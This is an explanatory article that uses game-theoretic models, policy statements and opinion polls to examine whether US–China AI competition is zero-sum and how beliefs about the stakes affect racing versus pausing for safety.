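# Is AI competition zero-sum? How beliefs about the stakes affect cooperation on safety

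## What does it mean to call AI competition zero-sum?

Companies and governments are competing to develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, are American or Chinese, and the United States and China are the leading states. Some people involved in the competition think the first to build a decisively capable system will take nearly everything. Others think all sides could share most of the benefits, and that the worst outcome, losing human control of such a system, would harm everyone wherever it began.

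The disagreement matters for safety because it concerns whether rivals have anything to negotiate about. Two competitors who would both gain by slowing down, or by letting each other inspect their work, have a reason to seek an agreement. They have no such reason in a zero-sum contest, because whatever one side gains, the other loses.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The players are those who choose, in this case two states or two companies. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, counting everything the player cares about, from money and safety to prestige. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who like different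 coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Once both are in the same shop, neither gains by leaving alone. So the game has two equilibria, and the theory doesn't determine which one the friends will reach.

In a zero-sum game, the two players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome. Suppose two rivals each have a payoff of 0, and one proposes a treaty that would raise its own payoff to 2. The other's payoff would then fall to −2, so it would refuse. Redrafting the treaty would not help, because any clause that gives one side a point takes a point from the other.

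An interaction is positive-sum if both sides do better in at least one outcome than in another, for instance if they could get 3 each instead of 2 each. Rivals can still miss the better outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the most famous example to 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times to see whether they would settle into its equilibrium.

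### Four games of racing and restraint

Suppose each of two sides can either race, developing AI as fast as it can, or restrain itself, going slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Each side then faces four possible outcomes. In the first three rows below, 4 is the outcome a side likes best and 1 is the outcome it likes least. The games are symmetric, so one row describes both sides.

| Game | Both restrain | Races alone | Both race | Restrains alone |
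|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Assurance game | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Deadlock | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Zero-sum game | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. The name comes from a story about two arrested accomplices, each of whom does better by confessing, whatever the other does. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of such scenarios for testing AI systems, includes one in which two hostile states decide whether to build autonomous strike drones. Both would do fairly well under verified limits, but each would do best by building drones while the other did not. A promise alone would not work, because each side would break it even if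 it were certain that the other would keep it. An agreement therefore needs enforcement, and with the numbers in the table, any penalty for racing of more than one point would be enough. Jervis adds in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that racing is no longer the only rational choice if the two sides expect to play repeatedly with no fixed end, because each can then respond in later rounds if the other races.

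The assurance game, or stag hunt, comes from Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, though each is tempted to leave and chase a rabbit. Here racing alone brings 3 and mutual restraint brings 4, so neither side wants to cheat a rival it trusts. But restraining alone is still the worst outcome, so there are two equilibria, one in which both sides restrain themselves and one in which both race. An agreement has to reassure each side that the other will hold back. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a contest for superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task) is a game of this kind, because racing would risk war, loss of control of the system and the collapse of the winner's own political order. They distinguish two ways to build confidence: commitments, which change the payoffs so that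 neither side gains by cheating, and verification, which lets each side see what the other is doing without changing the payoffs. They rely on verification because they doubt that any commitment between states could outweigh a threat to survival.

Deadlock looks like the prisoner's dilemma from outside because each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. But in deadlock, both sides prefer mutual racing, which brings each a payoff of 3, to mutual restraint, which brings only 2. There is no bargain to enforce and no fear to calm, so restraint would require changing what the two sides want or expect. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, relays political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that an analyst who sees conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why the parties missed a common interest.

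In the zero-sum game, each side again does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both sides end at 0, the same payoff they would get from mutual restraint, so even a perfectly enforced treaty would make neither better off.

Mutual racing is an equilibrium in all four games, so seeing two sides race does not reveal which game they are in. Wagner's advice is therefore only a sensible starting suspicion. The time span that an analyst chooses can also change the answer. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a single round is a deadlock: two unsafe developers earn 2 each and two safe ones earn 1 each. Over the whole race, though, unsafe developers build up a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe finish with 59 each. Two who are always unsafe each have an expected payoff of 68 multiplied by their chance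 of avoiding disaster, so safety yields more once the risk passes about 13 percent.

### How sure must a side be of its rival?

The assurance game is the only one in which a side's best choice depends on what its rival is likely to do. If p is the probability that the rival restrains itself, restraint yields an average payoff of 1 + 3p (4 if the rival also restrains itself, 1 if it races). Racing yields an average of 2 + p (3 if the rival restrains itself, 2 if it also races). Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing when p is at least one half. A government that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to hold back expects 2.8 from restraint and 2.6 from racing. At 40 percent, it expects 2.2 from restraint and 2.4 from racing, so it races even though it still prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome.

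The 50 percent limit depends on these particular payoffs. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) gives the general rule. It sets the payoff from mutual restraint at 1 and from mutual racing at 0, and writes g for the payoff from racing alone and l for the loss from restraining alone. Mutual restraint is then possible only if each side believes the chance that its rival is a committed racer is at most (1 − g)/(1 − g + l). With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, both g and l equal one half, so the limit is again 50 percent.

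The more a side loses by restraining itself alone, the surer it must be that its rival will show restraint too. If restraining alone were worth −5 instead of 1, a side would need to be 87.5 percent sure. Jervis makes the same point with a starving hunter, who will chase the rabbit even if he likes venison and trusts his companions. A larger gain from mutual restraint lowers the confidence needed. Katzke and Futerman use illustrative payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint and 2, 1 and 0 for the other outcomes, and on those figures a side needs to be only about 11 percent sure. Two analysts can therefore agree that AI is an assurance game and still differ widely over how much reassurance a treaty must provide.

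### Race, winner-take-all and zero-sum

Public argument about AI tends to treat three claims as one: that two powers are in a race, that one of them will win, and that the winner will profit at the loser's expense. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) describes and opposes a view that combines all three. Each claim can be true while the others are false.

A contest is a race if it matters who arrives first. Drug companies may race to develop a vaccine, and the public gains whichever company wins. Whether AI is a race in the military sense depends on how its capability grows. Katzke and Futerman note that a sudden leap would reward the first state to make it, but that other states could probably keep pace if AI spread gradually through economies, as industrial technology did.

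A contest can be winner-take-all without being zero-sum, because the competitors' combined gain also depends on how much they spend competing. Imagine two companies with equal chances at a patent worth 100, which only one can hold. If each spends 40 on rushing, each can expect to come out 10 ahead. If they agree to take their time and spend 10 each, each can expect to come out 40 ahead, even though only one will get the patent.

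To call AI competition zero-sum is to claim that one side gains exactly what the other loses in every possible outcome. A single possible outcome that is bad for both sides makes the claim false. In a zero-sum game, if a catastrophe made one side lose 10, the other would gain 10, so a catastrophe that ruins both sides cannot occur.

The game in the table is no longer zero-sum once such a disaster is added. Suppose that any racing, by one side or both, brings a chance of a catastrophe that leaves each side with a payoff of −10. This is a shared hazard, a risk that one developer creates and all of them bear. At a 10 percent chance, racing alone is worth 0.8, mutual restraint 0, mutual racing −1 and restraining alone −2.8, which is the order of a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, with the same prize for winning safely, racing alone drops to −0.4, below mutual restraint, and the two sides are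 in an assurance game. Even then, restraint is the better choice only for a side that is at least 80 percent sure its rival will also show restraint.

Roussel and colleagues make the same separation in their model of a contest for superintelligence. The winner's advantage, meaning the difference in value between winning safely and losing safely, can be so large that the winner takes everything. Separately, the cost of losing control can exceed the whole value of a safe win. Depending on the numbers, two states may inevitably race, or both may prefer a pause if they can trust each other to keep it.

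A state that knows a catastrophe would ruin everyone may still risk one. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will choose to build because the risk is lower.

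Babic and Wong conclude that AI is a stag hunt and that "race" is a misnomer. They use looser definitions than usual, identifying a stag hunt by the kind of resource at issue, whereas game theorists identify it by how the players rank the outcomes. Under the usual definition, a stag hunt can end in a race if the players distrust each other, so calling AI a stag hunt doesn't rule out a race. Even their example of a race, two teenagers driving at a cliff in *Rebel Without a Cause*, is not zero-sum, because both die if neither turns away.

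A government can also make a contest zero-sum by what it chooses to value. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines each side's security as its own capability minus its rival's capability times a "rivalry coefficient". If that coefficient is one, the two sides' security scores always add up to zero, so slowing down together wouldn't help either side unless it also valued safety, which the formula omits.

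### What each side believes about the other

So far we have assumed that both sides know the payoffs. Real governments act on estimates, which can go wrong in several places. A government's beliefs about the payoffs may differ from what would actually follow from racing or restraint. Jervis recalls the American dispute over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country could safely let the Soviet Union take a lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. He also quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, but never considered that neither might build. The author admitted that if both built, both would have spent a good deal of money for nothing, but still recommended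 building.

What each side thinks its rival believes is irrelevant in a prisoner's dilemma because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a player needs to know only its own payoffs to see that it should defect. In an assurance game, these beliefs can determine the outcome. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe a trusted player that distrusts its rival. The trusted player races out of fear, and the rival foresees this and races too, even if it would have preferred mutual restraint.

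An even smaller error can cause a race. Suppose two states both have the payoffs of the assurance game, and each correctly believes that the other does too. Neither holds a zero-sum belief, the belief that a rival's gain is its own loss. But each thinks it 60 percent likely that the other sees it as a committed racer. A rival with that opinion would race in self-defence, so each state puts the chance of restraint at 40 percent at most. At 40 percent, as calculated above, racing is worth 2.4 and restraint 2.2. So both race, each sees the other act as a committed racer would, and both get 2 instead of the 4 they would have got if both had shown restraint.

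Small doubts can grow into large ones in the same way. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, develop an argument they credit to the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose 2 percent of governments would race no matter what. A few others would race if they saw a 2 percent risk that their rival would, which brings the total to perhaps 5 percent. Governments that would race at a 5 percent risk then join them, and so on. If governments are uncertain enough about how inclined their rivals are to race, this continues until every government races, even though any two rivals almost certainly both prefer restraint.

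In the same model, unenforceable talk before the decision can cut the chance of a race from certainty to nearly zero, provided that committed racers are rare. Talk carries information because moderately fearful governments most want to know what the other side will do, and will admit to a hawkish stance to reduce that uncertainty. Talk would be useless in a prisoner's dilemma. Even when talk works, a conciliatory message can come from either the least fearful governments or the committed racers. Baliga and Sjöström cite the naval accord of 1935, in which Hitler agreed to hold the German fleet to 35 percent of the size of the British one without intending to keep his word.

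## Who believes that the AI race has one winner, and why?

The Trump administration made the one-winner view official policy in July 2025. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) declares that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI and must win it, as it won the space race. The plan predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Trump has since proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

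### What would count as winning?

Some American officials define winning as selling the most technology. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, said victory would mean that "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, models and software. His colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed talk of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly every mental task, as a harmful distraction. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which reports both remarks, links this view to a policy of exporting American technology as widely as possible. But a market can have a leader without having a single winner. If American companies served 70 percent of the world's AI users and Chinese companies served the rest, China would be behind, but it would still have an AI industry and could keep competing.

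Others think the prize is power over rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and that a lead of "mere months" could be enough. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the wider doctrine that, beyond some point, the leader could keep or widen its advantage indefinitely.

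Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar argument for restricting exports of advanced chips. He warns that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies should develop AI quickly while denying its rivals the chips they need. Authoritarian countries could then become liberal democracies and share the economic benefits, or face a coalition with a superior military. By September 2026 he was calling for slower development, but only to the extent that American companies could still keep their lead over China.

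Neither man describes a zero-sum game. Amodei's coalition would share the benefits with countries that accepted its terms, so both sides could gain. Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly because he fears that a badly designed superintelligence would harm everyone. He argues that a country well ahead can "cash in" part of its lead by spending that time on safety, then use its strength to set up an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues point out that for this plan to work, China would have to refrain from attacking first, Washington would have to be able to intimidate or disarm Beijing without unacceptable losses, and an American government would have to want to use its lead for safety.

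Some people who believe in a single winner oppose racing. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang write that a state with a monopoly on superintelligence could reshape world affairs on its own terms. They conclude that states should deter each other from building it by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close. Katzke and Futerman also assume that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, and conclude that a race for it would be self-defeating.

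### How China describes the contest

Chinese officials publicly reject the idea of an AI race. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September 2026 that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" serve no one's interest, according to the state newspaper Global Times (Chen, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, 2026). Xiao, of Tsinghua University, argues at greater length in *Beyond the AI Race* that AI development depends on supply chains, researchers and open-source software that cross borders. She adds that if governments believe one side's gain must be the other's loss, they will see even each other's precautions as hostile.

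China's leaders would have reason to say this even if they didn't believe it, because China has much less computing power than the United States and would benefit if Washington relaxed its export controls or American companies slowed down. China's planning documents are better evidence of what its leaders believe because they tell officials what to spend money on. In 2017 the government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. But its AI+ Initiative, the most detailed statement of its strategy, is about spreading AI through industry and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 commits the country only to "explore development paths" for general AI.

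Transformer reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led attempt to build AGI would require. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI, but their companies have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

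Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). The evidence supports him fairly well on superintelligence, although a secret programme would not appear in published plans. It doesn't show that Chinese leaders are indifferent to being ahead, since China's 2017 AI plan made leadership a national goal.

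### When is a statement evidence of belief?

American companies also have reasons to talk about a race. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. When the US government asked for comments on its AI action plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the need to beat it as a reason to relax copyright restrictions on training data.

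Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the AI race, and Nvidia and Anthropic each argue for the policy that suits their business. Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and sells no chips, wants tighter controls on chip exports. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the defence contractor Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Later that year he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which instead proposes a plan for mutual deterrence.

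Shortly after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that now manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres. He profits if investors come to share his views, which gives him a motive to exaggerate. That does not prove he is insincere, because he would also invest this way if he believed what he wrote. Since the fund is a bet that AI will grow, it would pay off just as well if several countries shared the lead.

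Decisions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of what officials believe than speeches are. The Biden administration restricted chip exports to China in 2022 even though this cost American companies sales, so its officials probably thought the lead in AI mattered a great deal. Trump's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China is harder to interpret. Rendall and colleagues take it as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were racing. But if winning means getting the world to use American technology, as Sacks believes, selling chips to China is a way to race.

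### What do opinion polls measure?

Most people have no contracts to win, so they have less reason than companies to exaggerate. But pollsters have mostly asked them about leadership in AI rather than whether the race has one winner.

For *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults between 22 and 28 June 2026 how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Some 43 percent said extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too important or not at all. Republicans and Republican leaners were more likely to choose one of the top two answers (54 percent) than Democrats and Democratic leaners (34 percent).

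RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 Americans in spring 2025. On a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest), 37 percent rated American leadership in developing and using AI a 10, and 72 percent rated it 6 or more. Asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader, 38 percent chose 10. RAND concludes that the public sees AI as a must-win contest. That goes beyond the answers, because respondents did not say what they would give up for leadership, or whether coming second would leave the country worse off than it is now. People who knew more about AI thought American leadership more important but were no more worried about Chinese leadership, which points away from rivalry as the motive. RAND suggests that for many Americans the attraction is the technology's promise.

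A June 2026 poll by the London consultancy Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries who was ahead in the AI race. The countries included the United States, Britain, India, Brazil and Nigeria, but not China. According to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, a clear majority in 11 of the countries put China ahead. "Majority" may be too strong, because the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* reports only that the share was at least 40 percent in Canada, Britain and France. That could make China the most common answer there without a majority choosing it.

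Answers to this question also vary greatly between polls. Futurism reports that 51 percent of Public First's American sample said the United States was leading, 24 percent said China, and 25 percent did not know. In the same month, Pew found that only 12 percent of Americans thought the United States was more advanced in developing AI, while 36 percent said China was. Pew let people answer that the two were equal, and 18 percent did, but that option cannot explain why the order reversed. Neither poll is a reliable guide to which country Americans believe is ahead.

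A survey of Chinese students comes closer to asking about common interests. Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities from 18 to 20 April 2024. Of these, 60.7 percent disagreed with the statement "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", and 25.7 percent agreed. Even so, more students opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems (43 percent) than supported one (35 percent). Only 17 percent thought that AI could eventually threaten the human race. Because these are elite students, their answers are weak evidence of opinion in China as a whole. Corvino and Li also warn that some students may have given the answer the government would prefer, since they had to supply their WeChat IDs to be paid.

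None of these questions measures zero-sum belief. Someone can want their country to lead the world in medicine and still be glad when foreign scientists find a cure. Pollsters could test for the belief by asking whether a Chinese advance in AI would make Americans worse off. They could also ask people to choose between both countries gaining, with China gaining more, and neither gaining anything.

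### From faster research to dominance

The winner's prize is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, the name the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it in 2014. It means a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its owner to dominate the world. The argument that AI could provide such a lead has three steps: AI speeds up AI research, faster research turns a small lead into a large one, and a large lead becomes military or economic dominance. Someone who gives each step a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 34 percent, and so can find every step likely but still doubt the conclusion. Even so, a government might well act on a one-in-three chance that its rival will dominate the world.

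The idea that AI speeds up AI research has the most support. Rendall and colleagues note that AI already plays a crucial role in AI engineering. They see this as a possible early stage of an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI helps build a better one. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of the participants gave at least even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

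Sceptics reply that extra computing power and data bring ever smaller improvements. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that this makes it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. Algorithmic progress could get around the problem if each generation of AI found better algorithms than the last, but no one knows whether those gains would shrink too.

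A small lead could become decisive if AI speeds up research. Suppose one country is two months ahead when its research becomes ten times faster. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader will have made as much progress as it would once have made in 20 months. This is why Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from something far beyond it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also describes a small lead that grows rapidly once one side automates its research. But it stresses that reaching some level of AI first does not automatically make a country supreme. Supremacy depends on the size of the gap, so China would probably keep its power if its AI always stayed nearly as good as America's.

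So far, the American lead over China has shrunk. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the lead in frontier models at two or three months, down from 12 to 14 months, even though Washington was tightening its export controls. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. These figures are strong evidence that a lead doesn't last under present conditions. They are weaker evidence about what would happen after one side automated its research, because the argument is that automation would change those conditions. The leader in the example above also had a lead of two months.

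Followers catch up partly by copying. Some companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and build on. A rival can also train its own system on a leading model's answers, which is called distillation, or steal the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. A leader could protect itself somewhat by keeping its best models private and improving its security, perhaps with AI's help.

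The cost of a given capability also falls as algorithms and chips improve. Rendall and colleagues expect that people will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If so, a monopoly cannot last unless the leader acts to preserve it, but it could last long enough to matter. The Asia Society compares AI to the atomic bomb. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, but it did not use those years to subdue the Soviet Union. Anyone who believes AI will give the leader a decisive advantage has to explain why that leader would be more able, or more willing, to make its lead permanent.

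To dominate another nuclear power, the leader would also have to overcome its nuclear deterrent. AI might help the leader find the other side's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. The political scientist James Fearon argues that the other side could take countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe add that new general-purpose technologies have not usually brought quick military dominance. Military strength depends largely on having many weapons, and a state with a brilliant drone design still has to manufacture the drones. A state that saw itself falling behind could sabotage the leader's data centres or fire missiles at them. That might prevent the leader from gaining a decisive advantage, but it could start a war.

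The political scientist Colin Kahl raises a different objection to the idea that one country will dominate economically. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he argues that the United States and China are competing in several fields at once. American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent, but Chinese companies could still do better at selling cheap models abroad and at putting AI into factories and machines. Kahl therefore expects an "asymmetric" world in which each country leads in different fields. In an earlier article, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre counted at least five separate races.

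Kahl's argument works well against the hope that the whole world will run on American technology, but less well against Aschenbrenner, because a superintelligence could presumably improve robots, factories and weapons all at once. The disagreement is mainly about how long physical production would hold back a country with much better software.

### Would the winner get the prize?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to a tension within the argument. A small lead is most likely to become decisive if there is an intelligence explosion, but such fast progress also leaves less time to make each system safe, which raises the risk that people lose control of it. If the leading country lost control of its AI, no country would have a decisive advantage.

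They illustrate their case with three sets of payoffs. The first is the prisoner's dilemma that they think advocates of racing have in mind. In the second, they lower the value of mutual racing to reflect the risk of catastrophe. In the third, they also lower the value of racing alone, because the winner may never gain a decisive advantage.

| Payoffs | Both restrain | Races alone | Both race | Restrains alone |
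|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates of racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| With the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| With doubts about the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They conclude from the last row that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, since it brings no more than restraint if the rival holds back. But with these payoffs, racing is still the safer choice. It brings 1 instead of 0 if the rival races, so a government with the slightest doubt about its rival would race. Racing alone must be worth less than 3 for restraint to be the better choice when the rival also holds back. If it were worth 2, the game would be an assurance game.

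Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers. They also acknowledge that these payoffs may be too favourable to racing, because human extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory. Their argument depends on that point, because doubts about a decisive advantage only make the prize smaller, and a smaller prize can still justify racing if racing does the winner no extra harm.

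### Can talk of a race start one?

People who argue for racing also assume that the other side is racing or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that acting on this assumption could make it true. If the United States speeds up, Chinese leaders may conclude that they must do the same to avoid domination, or that mutual restraint is impossible. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Xiao also worry that talk of a race will be self-reinforcing.

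Whether hostile talk can cause a race depends on what game the two sides think they are in. It changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock, but in an assurance game, a few speeches about dominance might make a nervous government distrust its rival enough to race. Talk can also change what a government thinks the prize is. Chinese planners have tended to compare AI to electricity or the steam engine. If American officials persuaded them that it was more like a weapon that only one country could have, they might start to see the competition as a prisoner's dilemma.

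There is little direct evidence that this has happened. Transformer reports that Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the American action plan came out. A Chinese participant said that its opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a plausible account of how the talk could do harm, but it is one person's remark about a debate and doesn't show that Chinese policy changed. China's ambitions have also influenced American views. American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China published its plan to become a world leader in AI.

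A change in China's behavior would be better evidence. The claim would look much stronger if the government began to pool computing power, keep leading models secret and restrict the movement of researchers soon after American declarations of a race, and stronger still if officials cited those declarations as the reason. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw few such signs in either country, as researchers still moved between them and many of the leading models were open-weight.

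Even then, it would be hard to separate the effects of words and actions. Export controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry whatever American politicians say, and a technical breakthrough could make both governments spend more at the same time. The most useful test would be a period when American rhetoric changed while export rules and the technology stayed much the same. Experiments can show whether the word "race" changes individuals' choices, but the results may not apply to governments, which have intelligence agencies, budgets and years to watch what their rivals do.

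## How does the size of the prize change the choice between racing and pausing?

Even if AI competition will have a single winner, the choice between racing and pausing also depends on how dangerous a race would be and how much of that danger a state could avoid by holding back. Several mathematical models of this tradeoff give different results, but all include some version of the winner's advantage.

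### Buying speed with safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that many later ones start from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a team that wins with s = 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

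A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. Here e is enmity, which is the same as the winner's advantage. When e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes a little more likely to win, but also a little more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. If nobody knows how capable any team is, each of n teams chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. With two teams and μ = 1, halving enmity from e = 1 to e = 0.5 cuts the risk of disaster from 50 percent to zero. A larger μ also reduces the risk, because cutting safety then makes up for less of a gap in capability. Adding teams usually increases the risk. At e = 1 and μ = 2, it rises from zero with two teams to 60 percent with five.

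### Why knowing more can raise the danger

Teams that know more about each other's capabilities, or even about their own, may take more risks. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated with formulas from Armstrong and colleagues.

| What the teams know | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 56% |
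| Everyone's capability | 42% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak has little hope of winning safely, so it takes more risks. If all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, because the leader has to cut safety until the second team no longer gains by trying to overtake it. In equilibrium, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster.

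Public knowledge is not always worse than private knowledge, as the right-hand column shows. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) explain why in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. States compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close. The paper also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning.

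None of this makes secrecy a good general policy. The safest row requires teams to be ignorant even of their own abilities, which was easier to imagine in 2013 than now, when companies publish benchmark scores. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Their result also concerns knowledge of what a rival can do, not of whether it is holding back, and in an assurance game the second kind of knowledge may be what makes restraint possible.

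### Two states decide whether to pause

Armstrong and colleagues never let a disaster be worse than total defeat. Roussel and colleagues drop this limit in their 2026 model of two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The model has four variables:

- Δ, the capability gap, is how far the stronger state is ahead. It is 0 for equal rivals.
- W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the loser gets nothing).
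- C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. It can be greater than 1.
- σ, technological uncertainty, is how far luck can override a lead in capability.

If both states make the same choice, the stronger one wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the gap between them. This logistic curve starts at 50 percent for equal rivals and approaches 100 percent as the gap grows. With σ = 0.1, the stronger state has a 73 percent chance of winning when the gap is 0.1 and an 88 percent chance when it is 0.2.

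A pausing state has a safety level of 1 and a racing state has 0.85, so if a racing state wins, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. But racing also gives a state 0.15 more capability than a pausing rival. Between equal rivals with σ = 0.1, that raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W. A catastrophe is worth −C to both states, whichever state causes it.

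These figures give the following average payoffs for each of two equal rivals.

| Outcome | W = 1 | W = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.500 | 0.650 |
| Races alone | 0.695 − 0.123C | 0.750 − 0.123C |
| Both race | 0.425 − 0.150C | 0.553 − 0.150C |
| Pauses alone | 0.182 − 0.123C | 0.391 − 0.123C |

For example, a state that races alone when W = 1 has an 82 percent chance of winning. If it wins, the outcome is safe 85 percent of the time, which adds 0.695 to its expected payoff, and catastrophic 15 percent of the time, which subtracts 0.123C.

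### How bad must a catastrophe be?

Suppose the rival pauses and W = 1. Pausing brings 0.5 and racing brings 0.695 − 0.123C, so pausing becomes the best reply once C reaches about 1.59. If W = 0.7, meaning the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of a safe win, the threshold drops to about 0.81. A mutual pause is then stable with about half as much fear of catastrophe.

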